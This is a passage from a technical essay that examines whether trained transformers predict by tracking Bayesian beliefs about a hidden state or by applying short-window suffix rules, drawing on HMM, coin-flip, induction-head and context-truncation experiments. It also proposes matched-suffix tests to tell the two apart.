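Only the first row tests a complete algorithm. The second row uses the same counts, so the extra nine points come from choosing the string's length after seeing the network's prediction. The 78% rule set cannot predict the network's output in advance because it does not specify when each rule applies. Nguyen makes this distinction too, calling the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations.

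The fixed rule's prediction differed from the network's top choice more than 40% of the time, so the rule can't fully explain the network's predictions. During training, the network eventually began to move away from the best rule using four or fewer tokens, while it kept getting closer to rules using six or seven.

Nguyen also trained the same network five times on differently shuffled data. When the five versions gave similar probabilities, a simple rule usually fitted them well, even for strings that were rare in the training data. Because no single rule can fit all the versions when they disagree, researchers need to measure how much they vary before treating a small mismatch as evidence against an algorithm.

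### Networks that are told the source

The comparisons on prompts mix errors from learning the HMM with errors from tracking its state. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) removed the errors from learning the HMM. Every training sequence came from a new HMM with five states and five tokens, so the network could not memorise the HMMs. A ten-token header described each HMM's transition and emission probabilities, so the network did not have to infer them.

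Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with nine layers and 2.68 million parameters on sequences of 20 observations. Their main measure was the average gap between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of the exact Bayesian answer. This gap was 0.000075 bits at the training length, 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 observations and 0.0288 bits on sequences of 50. Different predictions can have the same entropy, as probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64 for "a" do, so the researchers also compared whole distributions at the training length. They report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These two figures are inconsistent, since Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to about 0.007 for a divergence that small, but either one indicates a close match.

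Their description of the task is also inconsistent. In one part, the network predicts the next observation, and in another, it outputs the probabilities of the current hidden state. The second task would directly train the network to output a belief. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) found that transformers learned to infer beliefs on every HMM tested when the training data included the true beliefs, although they had difficulty with some HMMs. The same paper proves that a transformer with L layers can fit any HMM on sequences of at least 2^L tokens, so nine layers are enough in principle for 512 tokens, far more than this experiment used.

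Agarwal and colleagues compared four architectures on the same task. A feed-forward network (MLP) that received the whole sequence had an error of about 0.40 bits, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal state with each token, had an error of 0.41 bits. Mamba, a newer recurrent design in which the input controls what the state retains, had an error of 0.024 bits. The transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the main transformer, although the two were almost the same size. The precision of the main result therefore depends strongly on details of the set-up.

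The failures of the MLP and the LSTM are not evidence against suffix rules. The LSTM's structure suits a recursive belief update, but it did not learn one under this training procedure. Agarwal and colleagues report that the MLP defaulted to overall token frequencies, which made it a much weaker alternative than a filter that uses the header and the last few observations.

### Does success on longer sequences imply recursion?

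On sequences longer than the 20 steps used in training, the error grew smoothly with position, with no visible break at 20. Agarwal and colleagues call this strong evidence of a "position-independent recursive algorithm", as opposed to a computation memorised for 20 steps. The result counts against memorisation, but it does not distinguish a recursive algorithm from a sliding window. A rule that always applies the same calculation to the last eight observations is also independent of position, and would work just as well at step 50 as at step 20 without passing a belief from one step to the next.

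The error also grows more abruptly than the averages show. The network's predictions for the first 20 observations cannot depend on later ones, so their error should be the same in longer sequences. If so, the error calculated from the three averages is about 0.037 bits for observations 21 to 30 and 0.053 bits for observations 31 to 50. The error for observations 21 to 30, just past the training length, is about 500 times the average for the first 20, but still less than a tenth of the MLP's.

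Neither a recursion nor a sliding window would produce this rise if computed without error. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to numerical drift that accumulates over the sequence. In an HMM that forgets its past, however, small errors in a belief also fade, so drift should level off quickly. The network's position coding may be a better explanation. The transformer learned a separate vector for each position, and training on sequences of 20 observations would leave the vectors for later positions untrained.

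They also trained a variant of the transformer without attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 observations, the training length, but 0.56 bits at 30. Outputs at the training length can therefore reveal little about what a network has learned, since two networks that both looked nearly exact there had learned computations that extended very differently to longer sequences.

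The paper does not compare the network with a truncated filter, the obvious baseline for the recursion claim. This comparison would take little computation, since it only requires lengthening the filter's window until its error is as low as the network's.

The way the HMMs were drawn suggests that this window would be short. Agarwal and colleagues drew each row of the transition table uniformly from all possible probability distributions. In *Circular Law Theorem for Random Markov Matrices*, Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï (2008) proved that almost all the eigenvalues of large tables drawn this way lie within about 1/√n of zero, where n is the number of states. Chafaï (2007), in *The Dirichlet Markov Ensemble*, had conjectured from simulations that the second-largest eigenvalue is also about this size. With five states, 1/√n is roughly 0.45, although five states is far from large and individual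 tables will vary.

At that rate, the influence of a wrong starting belief falls to about 2% after five steps and 0.03% after ten, even before new observations correct it. A window of about five observations might match the network's error of 0.029 bits on the longest sequences. Matching its error of 0.000075 bits at the training length would take perhaps a dozen, or more if a few slow HMMs dominate the average. These rough estimates suggest that the result at the training length rules out windows of two or three observations, and that the result at length 50 rules out very little more.

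*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) later described the finding in stronger terms, citing these experiments as a demonstration of exact Bayesian filtering in HMMs. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the function from inputs to outputs. The evidence supports that claim well up to the training length, but the outputs do not establish that the network reaches its answers by recursion.

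### Choosing sources on which the candidates disagree

The Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, which limits what any comparison of outputs can achieve. If m is the model's prediction, and p and q are the predictions of two candidates, then

$$\lvert d(m,p) - d(m,q) \rvert \le d(p,q)$$

The same holds for distances averaged over many contexts. A model can therefore be much closer to one candidate than to another only if the candidates are far apart. On the two-state source, the optimal predictor and the best rule based on four tokens are less than about 0.02 apart on average, a difference small enough that a model's imperfections could easily hide it.

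When the state changes more slowly, old tokens are more useful, so predictions from short and long memories differ more. Noisier tokens also increase this difference, up to a point, because the predictor has to combine more of them. But noise narrows the range of sensible predictions. If state A emitted "a" with probability 0.6 and state B with probability 0.4, every prediction based on a belief would lie between those two values, and no two could be more than 0.14 apart. At maximum noise, all good predictors make the same prediction. A useful test source therefore changes state slowly and emits tokens that are informative but not decisive.

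Choosing which positions to score can help even more. In the source that copies 5 of every 95 bits, the optimal predictor and the best rule that uses 94 tokens differ by 0.03 on average but by 0.54 on the copied bits.

A third option is to change the source after training. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares transformers with a Bayesian predictor that keeps the assumptions built into the training data, and tests both on mismatched sources and on sources that change over time. Neither predictor receives a signal that the conditions are different. A network that has only learned to imitate the Bayesian answers on familiar sequences need not make the Bayesian predictor's errors on unfamiliar ones. The comparison uses the same histories for both predictors and calculates uncertainty across whole sequences, since errors at neighbouring tokens are not independent.

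## When the model must learn the source from the prompt

A short window works well when old tokens stop being useful. If a model does not know the source in advance, old tokens stay useful because every token is evidence about which source produced the prompt. A fixed rule that uses only the last few tokens leaves out most of this evidence, so its predictions do not improve as the prompt grows.

### A coin with an unknown bias

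Riechers and colleagues derive the exact loss for a coin whose probability of heads, p, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 and stays fixed throughout a sequence. After ℓ tosses with k heads, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(ℓ + 2). Averaged over all possible coins, every number of heads from 0 to ℓ has the same chance of occurring, 1/(ℓ + 1). When the ideal forecast for heads is q, the expected loss on the next toss is the entropy B(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The average loss after ℓ tosses is therefore

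$$h_\ell = \frac{1}{\ell+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\ell} B\!\left(\frac{k+1}{\ell+2}\right)$$

As ℓ grows, the forecasts in this sum fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so the sum approaches ℓ + 2 times the area under B, which is exactly half a nat. This gives

$$h_\ell \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell+2}{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(\ell+1)}$$

A predictor that knew each coin's bias would lose half a nat per toss on average. The excess loss of an observer who has to learn the bias is therefore about 1/(2ℓ), and it halves whenever the number of tosses doubles. The exact formula gives these values:

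| Tosses the predictor uses | Loss (nats per toss) | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.137 |
| 5 | 0.564 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

After 100 tosses, a predictor that uses only the last five loses 0.564 nats per toss, while one that uses all of them loses 0.505. Over the next 100 tosses, the five-toss predictor's excess loss adds up to about 6.4 nats and the full-count predictor's to about 0.35. If 80 of the first 100 tosses were heads but only two of the last five were, the full-count predictor gives heads a probability of 0.79 and the five-toss predictor gives it 0.43.

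Here I is infinite, because a sum of terms like 1/(2ℓ) grows without limit, so the I/L bound does not help. Reducing the excess loss to 0.005 nats takes a window of about 100 tosses, compared with three tokens on the two-state source.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from collections of coins with evenly spaced biases, and the networks' losses converged to the predicted curves. The curve for a fair coin rises before it falls. The loss is 0.693 nats on the first toss and, with very many coins in the collection, 0.752 on the second, because the first result makes a biased coin seem more likely.

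### Do networks count all the tosses?

A loss curve that keeps falling already rules out predictions based only on a short, fixed window of recent tosses. Changing the coin mid-sequence is a sharper test, because predictions based on a count of all the tosses should then be poor. *Learning Source Structure* includes this test on a small transformer trained only on coins that never change, with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The test coin gave heads with probability 0.2 for 128 tosses and 0.8 for the next 128.

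By the end of the sequence, a full count contains about as many heads as tails, so it forecasts roughly even odds. Its loss is 0.280 bits per toss higher than that of a predictor that knows the current bias. The transformer's excess loss was 0.276 bits, so it made about the same error as a full count. A five-toss window would have adapted almost at once, with an excess loss of only 0.08 bits.

A second network, trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, learned this narrower range of biases. On these coins, its total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the first network's. The exact calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits.

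Pre-trained language models seem to behave differently. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 8B a prompt of 100 flips, with a heads probability of 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. A count that gives every flip equal weight did not fit the models' forecasts. The fit was better, and in some cases almost perfect, with a count that multiplies all earlier evidence by a constant below one at each new flip. With a constant of 0.9, for example, a flip from ten steps ago has about a third of the weight of the latest flip. If the coin's bias never changes, this count estimates it about as precisely as a plain average of the last 19 flips.

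Discounting suits a coin whose bias may change, and nothing in the prompt rules that out, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. A discounted count fits both explanations. A model could compute it by updating two running totals, which is a form of belief tracking, or by giving recent tokens more attention, which is close to a suffix rule.

Other deviations fit neither explanation. Before seeing any flips, all the models that Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads. *BayesBench* (2026) reveals one flip per conversation turn. It found that smaller models' forecasts often stay too close to even odds, while larger models' forecasts are often closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence justifies.

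### How an induction head works

The networks of Edelman and colleagues predicted by counting what had followed the current token earlier in the prompt, so they used the entire prompt but still predicted from a short suffix. In a transformer, induction heads do this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by their behaviour, which is to make B more likely when A appears again if A was followed by B earlier in the prompt.

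The mechanism takes two attention layers. The prompt "aabbabaab" shows how they work together:

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into a separate part of its own residual stream. Each position now holds its own token and the preceding one.
2. In the second layer, the last position uses its own token, "b", as a search term. It attends to every position whose stored preceding token is "b". These are the fourth, fifth and seventh positions, each of which comes directly after a "b".
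3. The head averages the tokens at those positions, "b", "a" and "a", and so gives "a" a probability of two thirds.

This average is the raw frequency. The earlier estimate of 0.6 for this prompt includes one imaginary observation of each token, which follows from Bayes' rule if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. D'Angelo and colleagues show that a transformer can make this correction with a marker at the start of every sequence. The result is again 0.6 if the head always gives the marker as much attention as two matches and the marker contributes an even mixture of "a" and "b". This may be one reason the coin networks of Riechers and colleagues could not fit the first few tosses without such a marker.

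If the second layer gives every position equal weight, regardless of the token before it, it computes the overall frequency of each token in the prompt. For a coin, this is all the evidence available. The same design can therefore count coin tosses or estimate transitions without keeping a summary of the past that it updates token by token.

Such a head can also identify the source, at least when a single word reveals it. Riechers and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that mention either "Mr. Dursley" or "Mr. Wonka" among filler words, but never both. The first appearance of either name reveals the source, and an induction head can then supply the right name after every later "Mr.". They also trained a recurrent network, which has no attention and so cannot form an induction head. It reached nearly the same loss at every position. Copying an earlier name and remembering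 which source is present lead to the same predictions here, so the loss cannot distinguish them.

Large pre-trained models contain induction heads too. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest matching scores and concluded that induction heads are essential for learning from a few examples in a prompt. The matching need not involve identical tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second type of head that copies whole words or other units of meaning. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

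### Combining long and short matches

Exact matching fails when the current suffix is rare. Suppose a model should predict from the last two tokens and the prompt is "abdabdcb". The pair "cb" has not appeared before, so there is nothing to copy. But "b" has appeared twice earlier, each time followed by "d".

The induction head of D'Angelo and colleagues uses partial matches like these. For every earlier position j, it counts the places $m_j$ in which the k tokens before j agree with the last k tokens of the prompt. It then predicts

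$$P(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\beta m_j}\,\mathbf{1}[x_j = x]}{\sum_j e^{\beta m_j}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x_j = x]$ is 1 if the token at position j is x and 0 otherwise. Each place that agrees multiplies the weight of a position by $e^\beta$. With $e^\beta$ = 10 and k = 2, the two "d"s in the example each have a weight of 10, and the four remaining positions each have a weight of 1. The head gives "d" a probability of 20/24, or 0.83. If "cb" had appeared once before, followed by "a", that single full match would have a weight of 100 and would outweigh both "d"s by five to one.

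D'Angelo and colleagues prove that this formula is a mixture of n-gram rules of every length up to k, including rules that skip positions. Longer matches dominate the mixture when the prompt contains them, and shorter ones dominate otherwise. This is called back-off in classical n-gram models, where it normally needs an explicit instruction, but here it follows from how attention weights work.

Trained networks use this mechanism. D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sources with five possible tokens, where the last two tokens determine the probabilities of the next, and drew new probabilities for every sequence. In one version of the task, contexts that shared their latest token also had similar probabilities, so partial matches were informative. The networks spread their attention over full and partial matches and beat every baseline that added a constant to the pair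 counts. A network with fixed weights and only two adjustable numbers, one for each position in the match, did as well as the fully trained ones. The trained networks also gave more weight to agreement on the latest token than on the one before it, which makes sense because only sharing the latest token made contexts' probabilities similar.

### Four ways to use a prompt

A network may also have seen the source before. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sequences that each came from one of a fixed set of Markov chains. They identified four algorithms that a network might use. It can memorise the chains and infer which one produced the prompt, or it can estimate the probabilities from the prompt alone. Either method can use how often single tokens occur or how often one token follows another.

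The four algorithms give different predictions in a small example. In chain 1, each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. In chain 2, every token is "a" with probability 0.7, whatever came before. The prompt is "aaabbb", and the two chains are equally likely at the start.

| Where the transition probabilities come from | Evidence from the prompt | Probability that "b" comes next |
|---|---|---|
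| The prompt | Single tokens | 0.50 |
| The prompt | Pairs | 0.75 |
| Memorised chains | Single tokens | 0.68 |
| Memorised chains | Pairs | 0.80 |

The pair-based memoriser, for instance, calculates that the five transitions are about five times as likely under chain 1 as under chain 2. It then averages the two chains' probabilities of "b", with weights of 0.83 for chain 1 and 0.17 for chain 2.

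Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, compared the outputs of two-layer transformers with all four algorithms throughout training, on familiar and new chains with ten tokens. Every network began by counting single tokens. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, while those trained on more abruptly switched to estimating transitions from pairs of tokens in the prompt, which also works on new chains. If there were fewer than roughly 7,000 training chains, the networks that had switched later started to memorise them anyway and became worse at predicting new ones.

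Gibson and colleagues also found that the networks that estimated transitions from the prompt used an induction head. The pair-based memorisers turned each neighbouring pair of tokens into a vector, averaged these vectors over the prompt, and combined the average with the current token to make a prediction. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain. Linear probes suggested that the average encoded the probability of each training chain, which makes it a belief about the source that the network uses to predict.

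This belief is much easier to compute than a belief about a hidden state. The log-likelihood of a Markov chain is a sum with one term for each pair of neighbouring tokens, so an average over pairs, together with the length of the prompt, contains all the evidence. The network can collect the pairs in parallel. In an HMM, the effect of a token on the belief depends on the belief before that token, so no such average is enough.

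A match with one of the four algorithms does not show which mechanism a model uses, either. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network with the averaging design and no induction head. When they trained it on enough chains and gave it enough room to store the average, it also learned to predict new chains from pair frequencies, and its predictions nearly matched those of an ideal induction head.

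### Why the strategy changes during training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these switches as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They compare two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor M considers only the sources in the training set, and the generalising predictor G considers every source that could have been in it. M predicts the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store each source. The explanation treats a network as a weighted average of the two predictors, with log odds in favour of M of

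$$\log\frac{w_M}{w_G} = c\,N^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower M's loss is on the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy, and the network generalises. As N grows, the gain may become larger than the penalty, and the network begins to memorise. More training sources increase the penalty and delay the switch to memorising.

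Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers, a, c and the strength of the complexity penalty, to networks at many stages of 11 training runs. In one task, each sequence is a series of draws from an urn with an unknown mixture of balls. Across many versions of this task, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the networks' outputs averaged 0.97. The complexity term is the weakest part of the account. It is based on how much ordinary compression software can shrink each predictor's code and data, which may not match how hard the predictor is for a transformer to learn.

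These results make "Bayesian" a poor label for distinguishing M from G, because both apply Bayes' rule and differ only in their sets of possible sources. A trained network can also fall between the two, in which case its outputs may match neither well, even though both describe part of what it does.

### Predicting after a token that has not appeared before

A token's first appearance in a prompt is a useful test because the model has no earlier occurrence to match. *Learning Source Structure* uses sources with 64 tokens. Each sequence has its own ranking of tokens from common to rare, and every token's transition probabilities are a distorted version of that ranking. What followed other tokens is therefore evidence about what will follow the new one.

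An induction head that matches only the latest token finds no match here, so it falls back on the overall token frequencies. When the distortions were strong, the loss of a predictor that used these frequencies was 0.211 bits higher than the ideal Bayesian predictor's after 64 tokens, while an eight-layer transformer's was only 0.012 bits higher. The comparison used 57 sequences, and the standard errors were 0.049 and 0.011 bits, but the frequency predictor's loss is still clearly higher than the transformer's. When the distortions were weak, overall frequencies were a good guide to the ranking, and the frequency predictor's loss was only about 0.05 bits higher than the ideal predictor's.

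In a control experiment, the transition probabilities of different tokens had no common ranking, so the best prediction after a new token was to treat all 64 tokens as equally likely. A transformer trained on these sources made almost exactly this prediction, with an extra loss of at most 0.0005 bits. The frequency predictor relied on irrelevant counts and lost 0.07 to 0.41 bits. The networks had therefore learned when other tokens' successors are informative, which neither a fixed suffix table nor simple copying can explain.

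The test does not show that the transformer computes the ideal predictor's probabilities over all possible rankings. A simpler correction might do nearly as well, such as counting how many different tokens each token has followed instead of how often it appears. *Learning Source Structure* cautions that agreement in loss does not prove that a network computes a Bayesian belief.

A related experiment measured how much remembering which token followed which improves prediction. It compared two matched transformers, one trained on ordinary sequences and the other on the same sequences with every token after the first shuffled, so that the second could learn only frequencies. When all tokens had the same transition probabilities, the network trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse because it relied on apparent patterns in the order that were not real. With moderately strong distortions,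 it needed 0.263 fewer bits per prediction than the other network after 64 tokens, compared with a 0.262-bit saving for the ideal predictor.

### Adding a hidden state

For all these sources, unlike for HMMs, an observer who knows the coin's bias or the chain's transition probabilities needs at most the last two tokens to predict the next one. The observer uses the rest of the prompt only to learn those probabilities. Success on these tasks therefore shows that a network learns from distant tokens, but not that it tracks a hidden state from moment to moment.

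The two-state source that produced "aab" requires both if its probabilities are unknown. Even after a very long prompt, an induction head that matches one token would follow the one-token rule and make the same forecast after every "b", although the correct probability depends on what came before. More data would not remove this error, because the head averages over all the states in which "b" has occurred and so misses information about the current state.

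A head that matched four tokens would nearly remove it once the prompt was long enough to estimate what follows each of the 16 possible strings. Deleting distant tokens would not distinguish this head from a belief tracker, because both would have learned the source from those tokens.

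## Tests that change or remove distant context

A fixed rule that uses only the last k tokens makes the same prediction whatever came before them. Experimenters can test for such a rule by hiding the earlier tokens from a model, or by replacing them with tokens that should lead to a different prediction. Hiding tokens is easier and works on ordinary text, but the results are harder to interpret.

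### How much recent text is enough?

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much recent text three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters need to predict the next token. At each sampled position, they hid everything except the last 32 tokens, then widened the window until the model gave the actual next token a probability at least 0.2 higher than any other token's. In long documents such as government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75 to 80% of the sampled predictions.

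That percentage covers only positions where the model was correct and confident with the full context. Vakilian and colleagues applied this filter so that they would not mistake the model's ordinary errors for a need for more text. The filter also removes positions where several continuations are plausible. Older evidence may matter more at those positions, because it can shift the probabilities without determining which continuation is correct.

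They also tried a criterion that ignores the actual next token and compares the model's whole distribution given a short window with its distribution given the full context. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the average KL divergence from the two distributions to their midpoint. With a limit of 0.2, short windows were still enough for many predictions, but the pattern was weaker. With a limit of 0.1, the required lengths were spread much more evenly, and some results were U-shaped, with many predictions needing only a short window and many others needing nearly all the text. The U shape came mainly from the shorter sequences.

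Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, found that a similar restriction substantially raised the average loss. Kim's models split a transformer into two parts with separate weights. One part stores information about each position, and the other reads it to predict the next token. Limiting the predicting part to the nearest 64 positions raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.40 nats per token across four such models. The same limit on every layer of an ordinary transformer raised it by 0.36 nats, which is like cutting the probability of a typical next token by 30%.

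The two results are compatible, even if we ignore the differences in models and window lengths. One measures how many predictions need distant text, while the other measures how much the average loss rises without it. If the loss stayed the same at 80% of positions and rose by 1.8 nats at the other 20%, the average would rise by 0.36 nats. A prediction can also pass the test of Vakilian and colleagues even when the correct token loses a lot of probability. If that token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 when the context is short, it can still lead the runner-up by 0.2, but the loss rises by 0.50 nats.

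Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested models with increasing amounts of text. On web pages, average loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. About half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty came from a growing group of tokens of which the models were almost certain, and the other half came from a slow drop in uncertainty about the rest. On poems, the loss seemed to level off.

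Kim's restriction also gives evidence about how models store old information. It applied only to the predicting part, so the storing part could still read the whole text and put a summary of it at the nearest 64 positions. If those positions had held everything the prediction needed, the restriction would have made predictions only slightly worse. The effect was larger, so the models apparently read some information directly from the distant positions. But Kim applied the limit without retraining, and a network may predict poorly under unfamiliar conditions even when it can access the information it needs.

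### The examples that truncation removes

Truncation has a more serious problem when a model learns its source from the prompt, because it removes both old evidence about the hidden state and the examples used to estimate a suffix rule's probabilities.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens from the two-state source without knowing its probabilities, and predicts by counting what followed earlier copies of the latest token. Cutting the prompt to 20 tokens leaves about ten such copies. By the coin calculation, an estimate from ten observations has an excess loss of about 0.039 nats, or 0.056 bits. This is about twice the 0.029 bits lost under the one-token rule by ignoring older evidence about the state. An experimenter would therefore find that the model depends strongly on distant tokens, even though it uses them only to estimate what follows the latest token.

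The same ambiguity affects natural text. Scheibner and colleagues read the continuing fall in loss as evidence of direct dependence between distant characters, but they also suggest that each text may have a fixed hidden property, such as its topic or style, that a reader estimates more precisely as the text goes on. They note that this alternative explanation would leave very little uncertainty, less than half a bit per character, once the property was known.

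*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a version of the alternative in which a reader gradually learns the grammar behind a text. It assumes that very old text would make almost no difference to a reader who already knew the grammar, so it attributes the slow decline to learning the grammar. The resulting formula fits measured losses, but it fits about equally well over a wide range of values for one of its constants, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

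### Same ending, different belief

A matched-suffix pair changes the evidence about the state and keeps the ending the same. For a network that already knows the two-state source, the simplest example is "aab" and "bbb":

| Predictor | Chance of "a" after "aab" | Chance of "a" after "bbb" |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| One-token rule | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Both contexts end in "b", so every one-token rule gives them the same prediction. The optimal predictions differ by 0.25. If a network's predictions differ by about that much in the right direction, it is using earlier tokens, even if it is not accurate overall.

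For a model that learns from the prompt, the two contexts must also contain the same examples. A test can ensure this by ending a long prompt with two blocks of tokens and swapping their order. With the blocks "aaab" and "abbb", one version of the prompt ends in "aaababbb" and the other in "abbbaaab". Both blocks start with "a" and end with "b", so the swap leaves the count of every pair of neighbouring tokens unchanged. A head that counts what followed earlier copies of "b" therefore makes the same prediction in both versions.

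The correct beliefs are very different. An observer who knows the source and starts from an even belief before the eight tokens gives "a" a probability of 0.30 after the version ending in "abbb" and 0.52 after the one ending in "aaab". A test that rules out a longer window of k tokens needs two blocks that share their first k tokens and their last k tokens but differ in between. Swapping them then preserves the count of every string of k + 1 tokens, which is all that a k-token rule can learn from if it weights all examples equally.

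Some models do not weight their examples equally. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the forecasts fitted a count that discounts old coin flips, and such a count would depend on the order of the blocks. A control can measure this effect by making the same swap in a prompt from an ordinary Markov chain, where older tokens add no information about the state. Any change in that prediction must come from the way the model weights its examples or from some other sensitivity to order.

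### Different endings, nearly the same belief

The converse test uses contexts with different endings that justify nearly the same belief. On the two-state source, "aaab" and "baba" are such a pair:

| Predictor | Chance of "a" after "aaab" | Chance of "a" after "baba" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token rule | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Best two-token rule | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Best three-token rule | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
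| Optimal | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

Three "a"s followed by a "b" are about as good evidence for state A as a mixed history that ends in "a". A model that tracks beliefs should therefore make nearly the same prediction in both contexts, while a rule that uses only the last few tokens should make different ones.

Agreement on such a pair is weak evidence by itself, because a model whose predictions didn't depend on its input would also pass. It is more informative if the same model gives different predictions for the matched-suffix pairs. In sources with more states, the experimenter must also match the whole belief, because next-token probabilities can coincide even when beliefs differ, as in the source with the random bit.

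### Choosing the length of the shared ending

Two contexts that share their last L tokens can rule out only windows of L tokens or fewer, so a longer shared ending gives a stronger result. But a longer ending also leaves a smaller difference to detect. A truncated filter, which uses only the last L tokens, computes the same belief for both contexts. If each correct belief is within ε of that belief, the two correct beliefs are within 2ε of each other, and by the bound of Hao and colleagues, ε shrinks as L grows.

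How fast the difference shrinks depends on the ending. The table below compares optimal predictions for the two-state source after a long run of "a" and after a long run of "b", each followed by the same k tokens:

| Shared tokens | Gap when the ending alternates ("…abab") | Gap when the ending is all "b" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.073 | 0.0005 |
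| 8 | 0.042 | below 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.024 | below 0.0001 |

After a run of "b", both observers soon become confident that the source is in state B. Alternating tokens favour neither state for long, so the older evidence keeps its influence. Choosing endings at random would often produce a much smaller gap than the largest the source allows.

Even with alternating endings, the gap becomes too small to measure as the shared text gets longer. Suppose random errors in the model's predictions change the measured gap by about 0.05 from pair to pair. With ten shared tokens, the average gap reaches twice its standard error after about 18 pairs. With 20 shared tokens, the gap is about 0.0015, and reaching the same threshold takes more than 4,000 pairs. Errors that always favour one side would not average out.

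Changing the source helps more than adding pairs. If the two-state source switched with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same ten-token alternating ending would leave a gap of 0.43, because the state would change so rarely that the long run before the ending would still largely determine the belief. This change suits networks trained on the source. A pre-trained model would need a longer prompt to learn such a slow source, and might fail because it had not learned the source.

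The number of shared tokens, k, should be at least as large as the suspected window. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a small transformer they trained on an HMM almost exactly matched a finite-window predictor with n = 8, so pairs for such a network should share at least eight tokens. Experiments should ideally test several values of k and compare the measured gap with the optimal gap at each. A suffix rule with a window of n tokens can produce a gap when k is less than n, but not when k is n or more. If a network tracks the belief through the entire past, its gap should stay near the optimal one at every k where the gap is large enough to measure.

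### Sources that defeat every short window

In some sources, the gap never shrinks. The standard example is the even process, in which 1s always come in runs of even length. It has two states, E and O. In state E, it either emits 0 and stays in E or emits 1 and moves to O, each with probability one half. In state O, it always emits 1 and returns to E.

The source is in E after any 0, and counting the 1s since then is enough to track its state. The next token is 1 with probability 0.5 after a 0 and twenty 1s, but with probability 1 after a 0 and twenty-one 1s, even though the two contexts share their last twenty tokens. The same gap occurs for every window length k, so no rule that uses only a fixed number of recent tokens can predict this source perfectly. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) points out that no finite Markov chain generates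 it.

Short-window rules can still capture some of the process's restrictions. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies* fitted a model with a memory of three symbols to the even process. Like the process, the model never produces 010. But three symbols are too few to exclude 01110, because after "111" the model's memory is the same whether the run started with those 1s or earlier.

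The even process is a demanding test only in rare contexts. A window that includes any 0 reveals the state exactly, so a k-token rule can fail only when all k tokens are 1s. For even k, the probability of this is $2^{-k/2}$:

| Window | Positions where all k tokens are 1s | Average excess loss of the best k-token rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.00025 |
| 40 | about 1 in a million | 0.0000002 |

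At those positions, the best k-token rule gives 1 a probability of two thirds, although the correct value is one half or one. This error adds an average of 0.25 bits to the loss at each such position, but these positions are so rare that the overall loss hardly changes. The I/L bound holds here too, even though perfect prediction needs unlimited memory.

Long runs of 1s are rare, so an experimenter has to construct them or search for them. Failures on these runs are also hard to interpret, because a network trained on ordinary samples has had almost no training on runs of forty and may predict badly there for that reason. Success on long runs is more informative, especially on runs longer than any in the training data.

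Other sources have the same weakness. *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning* (2023) describes one in which a past made up entirely of 0s never reveals the hidden state. In both cases, an uninformative symbol can by chance repeat any number of times, and the useful evidence comes before the run.

### Remembering a single bit

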